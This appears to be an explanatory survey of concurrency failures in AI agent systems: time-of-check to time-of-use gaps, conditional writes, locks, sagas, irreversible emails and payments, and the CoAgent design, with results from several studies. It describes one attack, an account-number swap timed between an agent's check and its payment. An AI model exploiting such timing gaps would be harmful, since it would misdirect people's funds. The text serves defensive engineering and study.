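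Most of the cars' uncertainty had the same cause, so sharing a single fact could have replaced many of the requests. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the context for a dark traffic signal. The blackout marking is now part of a shared world model, and somebody has to remove it when the power comes back.

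## Keeping a checked fact true until the action is done

A robot that has just seen that aisle 7 is clear still has to drive through it. If a clear aisle becomes blocked at a rate of 0.01 per second, the chance that it becomes blocked during a 20-second drive is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Software agents have the same problem whenever a fact can change between the last check and the moment an action takes effect.

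### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. It often happens by accident, but an attacker can also cause it. Suppose an agent confirms that supplier 12's bank details are correct, then spends several seconds preparing a payment to "supplier 12". Anyone who can edit the supplier's record can swap the account number during those seconds. The attacker doesn't have to deceive the model or break into its software, and the agent's log will show that it checked the details first.

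*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how exposed agents are. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, each with at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong reviewed the tasks by hand and found 56 in which a later call assumes that something read by an earlier call hasn't changed. These are opportunities for an attack, but the study didn't test how often one would succeed.

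Automatic detection missed most of the exposed tasks. GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and listed the risky pairs of calls, and a program watched for those pairs. The program caught 25% of the exposed tasks when it checked the benchmark's solutions, and 14% when it checked plans the agent had written. A newer model might make a better list, but tool descriptions alone don't show what the user asked for. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53.

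Fusing two calls into a single tool did much more, cutting the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to respond in between. With all three defenses together, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is probably the automatic detector's count, since manual labeling found vulnerabilities in 55 of 66 plans.

Agents that use a web browser have a similar weakness, because pages keep changing after they load. An advertisement may appear over the link an agent is about to click, or a price may rise after the agent has compared it with the user's limit. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents and found that the problem was widespread. They added a monitor that checks for relevant changes just before each action and cancels the action if it finds any. This cut the time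 between check and action from seconds to about a tenth of a second. A page can still change in that time, since a browser offers no way to freeze it while an agent acts.

### Re-reading and conditional writes

The weakest remedy is to reread the fact just before acting, as Chen and colleagues' program PlanFence does for a plan's inputs.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested re-reading and stronger remedies on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The study defined sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting somebody a role, and had other programs change the same records. When the changes came at random times, re-reading let through an unsafe write in at most 0.2% of attempts. Without any check, the figure reached 66% in one busy setting. But when a program made its change exactly between the re-reading and the write, 45.5% of the writes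 were unsafe, the same as with no check. Re-reading therefore gives little protection against somebody who can time the change, though it works well against accidents.

A conditional write, which AWS's enactors lacked, closes this gap because the database compares the versions and writes in one indivisible step. In the same scripted tests, conditional writes prevented every unsafe write.

Version checks also block many safe actions. Suppose a dataset has passed validation and an agent is about to publish it. If somebody adds an audit note to the dataset's record, the version goes from 17 to 18 and the database blocks the publication, although nothing important has changed. In tests where the only change was harmless, version checks blocked 80% of the actions.

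The version number also has to come from software rather than the model. Models sometimes got the number wrong when they copied it into their own requests, and Phi-4-mini, a small model, did so in 44% of its requests. If another change happened to raise the record's version to that wrong number, the check passed and an unsafe write could go through. This happened in 4.9% of cases across three models, and never when the software supplied the version it had recorded at the time of reading.

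The database can check the condition that matters instead of the version. For example, it can allow publishing only if validation has passed and nobody has published this yet. This check also prevented every unsafe write that the listed conditions covered, and it blocked none of the harmless cases. Overall, 74.4% of attempts succeeded safely, compared with 38.1% for version checks.

However, a condition protects only against problems the developer thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, and the conditions caught none of them. Version checks caught the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that involved other records, such as a job that had started to depend on a file just before an agent deleted it. Adding a search for such jobs to the delete command helped if the job's entry was already complete. If another program was still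 adding the entry when the deletion began, all 100 deletions went wrong. They stopped going wrong only when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

A single step also can't cover two separate systems. When one system held the permission and another held the data, the permission could lapse between the check and the write, and 9.1% of the writes in the precisely timed test were unsafe.

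### Locks, and holders that come back too late

A lock lets one agent use a record and makes the others wait. Most locks expire, as leases do, so an agent can lose its lock before it finishes acting. Suppose agent A takes a 30-second lock on a delivery record, but its model needs 40 seconds to respond. The lock expires, agent B takes the lock and changes the record, and then A overwrites B's change because it still acts as if it held the lock.

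To prevent this, the lock service can give each holder a higher number than the previous holder's, usually called a fencing token. If A has 33 and B has 34, the server that stores the record keeps track of the highest number it has received and rejects A's late write. B has to send its number with its first read of the record. Otherwise the server could accept A's write after that read, and B would overwrite it without having read it.

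Locking each tool call prevents almost no conflicts between agents, because each lock is released before the model plans its next step. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had four agents cancel and change the same customer orders. There were 4.97 conflicts per run with no protection and 4.91 with a lock on each call. Locking the whole workflow prevented all conflicts but made agents wait even for orders that no other agent was using.

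Locks also constrain only the agents that request them. If a fleet manager reserves aisle 7 for one robot, the other robots stay out, but a pallet can still fall into the aisle. To handle that part of the 18% risk, the robot has to keep checking the aisle while it drives and be able to stop.

### Validating at the end and compensating afterwards

With optimistic concurrency control, agents work on private copies without taking locks. When an agent finishes, the software checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If not, all the agent's changes take effect together. Otherwise the software discards them and the agent starts again. This suits program code, which is easy to copy. It is much harder on a live cluster, where, as Lyu and colleagues point out, an agent has to make a change for real to see its effect.

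A common variant, snapshot isolation, gives each agent a consistent copy and checks for conflicts only when the agent writes. Khan found that this let a stale fact through in 3 of 100 sessions. In each, an agent read an old version of a support ticket, wrote nothing and passed its decision on to the next agent, so there was no write to check. Serializable snapshot isolation, a stricter form, can prevent this if the software also checks agents that only read.

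Compensation lets each step in a sequence take effect immediately and reverses it if a later one fails. Database researchers call such a sequence a saga. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to language-model agents. In its example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the train booking fails, the software cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight, in reverse order. A language model writes the cancellation steps in advance. Because models are often poor at finding their own mistakes, a separate agent checks each result.

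A saga doesn't isolate agents from each other, because other agents can see and act on the hotel booking before it is cancelled. Lyu and colleagues object that SagaLLM claims the outcome will be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order, but has no mechanism to ensure this for several agents. SagaLLM's experiments tested how well models from early 2025 planned and replanned, for example when a delayed flight disrupted a family dinner, so they don't show whether the claim holds.

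### Emails and payments

Several of these remedies fail when the action is an email or a payment:

| Remedy | Change to a shared record | Email or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read just before acting | Shortens the gap | Shortens the gap |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | Closes the gap for that record | Usually fails, because the outside service can't see the record's version |
| Combine check and action | Closes the gap for the listed conditions | Works only for facts the service holds itself, such as an account balance |
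| Refuse expired lock holders | Stops late writes | Fails unless the service checks the numbers |
| Lock | Keeps other agents out | Keeps the fact true until sending, but can't take the message back |
| Validate at the end | Discards work based on old facts | Works only if the software holds the message until then |
| Compensate | Restores the old value | May recover a payment, but can't unsend an email |

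Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 workflows that should have ended without sending an email, for instance because an earlier step had failed or a fact had changed. With compensation, 400 of the emails went out, and 200 went out when the workflow was restarted from a saved checkpoint. None went out when the software held each email until the rest of the workflow was final. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a second set of workflows that should each have sent an email.

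Holding the message is the best of these options, but it depends on somebody labeling the tool correctly. When the researchers labeled email as reversible, 300 of the 500 emails went out. Two irreversible actions in one workflow are also a problem, because the software has to release them one after the other and can't recall the first if the second fails. *Atomix* acknowledges that only the outside services could fix this, for instance by letting an agent reserve both actions and then confirm them.

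*Cordon* (2026) similarly distinguishes local changes, which software can roll back, from external effects, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. Most systems offer neither. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey had any way to roll back. They also warn that restarting an agent can repeat a payment it has already made. A payment service can prevent this if the agent sends an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries.

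### How CoAgent repairs conflicts

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent for tasks that take too long for locks and change systems that nobody can copy. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the software puts them in order. The final result should match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order.
2. Each agent's changes take effect immediately. When an agent reads something, the software includes changes by agents earlier in the order and leaves out changes by later ones.
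3. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the software notifies the later agent and gives it the new value.
4. The later agent's model decides whether the change matters. If it does, the agent redoes only the steps that relied on the old value.
5. If two changes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, the software corrects this, if necessary by undoing the later agent's change first. Tools come with an undo script for this purpose.
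6. If a tool has no undo, as with an email or a payment, the software holds the call until all earlier agents have finished.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise agents could keep notifying each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. Agent 1 has to set x to half of y, and agent 2 has to set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each were then notified of the other's change, both would write 2, then 1, and so on. With a fixed order, only agent 2 is notified. It changes y to 2 and stops, which gives the same result as if agent 2 had started after agent 1 finished.

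In the canary run, one agent copied a faulty setting before another repaired the original. The copying agent received a notification and corrected its copy with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair. When validation was done at the end instead, the same agent lost about 32 seconds of work and had to start again.

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on their ten pairs of conflicting tasks:

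| Method | Speed relative to taking turns | Tokens relative to taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | Only 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04 | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Validation at the end | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | Misjudged notifications in 5% of runs |

A deadlock occurs when two agents each wait for a lock that the other holds. Deadlocks happened often because agents read widely at the start and so held many locks.

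CoAgent's correctness was within 5% of taking turns. In the five failed runs that made the difference, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided it didn't matter. Five errors in 100 runs are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%. The agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, so a stronger one may do better. But CoAgent guarantees a valid result only if the model judges every notification correctly. Holding an email until earlier agents finish doesn't help if the agent has already dismissed the notification that should have changed it. Before a protected action, it would be safer to add a check that doesn't depend on the model.

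The content of the notification probably matters a lot. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models tried them again. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they were given the current values, to 5.2% when they were also told that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which condition. The database would have blocked these retries too, whereas CoAgent leaves the decision to the model.

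CoAgent also needs information about what each tool reads and writes, which an ordinary command line doesn't provide. A second agent therefore builds suitable tools on request. Across 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools, and the working agent solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with only a command line. This shows that the tools are helpful, but not how well CoAgent handles conflicts, because the comparison was with a single agent working alone.

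### Why measured costs differ

Khan reports much lower costs for locks and validation. With serializable snapshot isolation, he found about 8% more tokens on one of three tasks and no clear difference on the others. Locks cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both maximums came from the task with a chain of three agents, and locks added little to the cost of the other two tasks.

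Much of the difference is due to how often agents conflict. Lyu and colleagues built every pair of tasks to conflict, while in Khan's planner-and-executor task the agents took turns. When Khan deliberately varied the amount of conflict in 155 further sessions with GPT-4o mini, the extra token cost of snapshot isolation followed a straight line:

extra tokens = 0.1% + 108% × abort rate

This gives about 11% more tokens at an abort rate of 0.1 and about 97% more at 0.9, so each abort added roughly one repeated generation.

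The amount of work lost per abort differs too. Khan's agents had to repeat one generation, while Lyu and colleagues' agents had to restart a whole task. Some of Khan's low figures also reflect work that never took effect. In his editor-and-reviewer task, both methods discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. Token counts leave out waiting time, which is the main drawback of locks. Khan estimates that waiting time grows several-fold when 16 agents compete for the same data.

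Both sets of numbers are correct, and a developer can choose between them by measuring how often agents conflict. Khan's numbers are the better guide for agents that rarely touch the same records and can save their work in small steps. Lyu and colleagues' results are more relevant to long tasks on one busy cluster.

### Would better models or existing methods be enough?

Yang and colleagues discuss several reasons why agents might not need new methods for this. One is that sufficiently capable models could settle conflicts by talking to each other. They reply that conflicts become almost certain as teams grow. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair has an independent 5% chance of a conflict, the chance of at least one conflict is 90%. Negotiating also uses tokens, and nobody can audit a rule that exists only in a model's weights.

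Yang and colleagues also argue that models would need training data on such conflicts, which doesn't exist. This reply is weaker because, as they suggest themselves, developers could generate the data by having agents work together. Better models should misjudge fewer notifications, and faster ones should leave a shorter gap between check and action, but they still need software that detects the change.

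Another view is that databases solved this problem decades ago. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) follows the database tradition closely, treating a whole agent task as a transaction. The task's changes take effect only if they meet its conditions and break no rules. Otherwise, the system rolls them back or compensates for them. Yang and colleagues reply that database methods don't transfer directly, because a lock blocks other agents for minutes and an abort wastes expensive inference. Lyu and colleagues add that many live systems don't allow rollback.

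These objections are convincing for whole tasks but not for the final write. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a conditional write typically took less than a millisecond and held no lock while the model was running. An agent can therefore plan for an hour without a lock and use an ordinary database check at the end.

Eventual agreement between copies is enough when agents only add independent items, such as findings in a research log. It fails when items compete. If two agents each book the last hotel room, merging their records keeps both bookings, and all copies then agree that two guests have the same room. Yang and colleagues also object that copies can agree with each other and still break a rule the application depends on.

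Developers already have tools such as separate branches and automatic tests. Yang and colleagues consider these a good starting point but want them to come with clear rules about what an agent can rely on while it is thinking. The existing tools help a lot with program code but less with a payment account or a live cluster, because an agent can't work on a separate copy of either.
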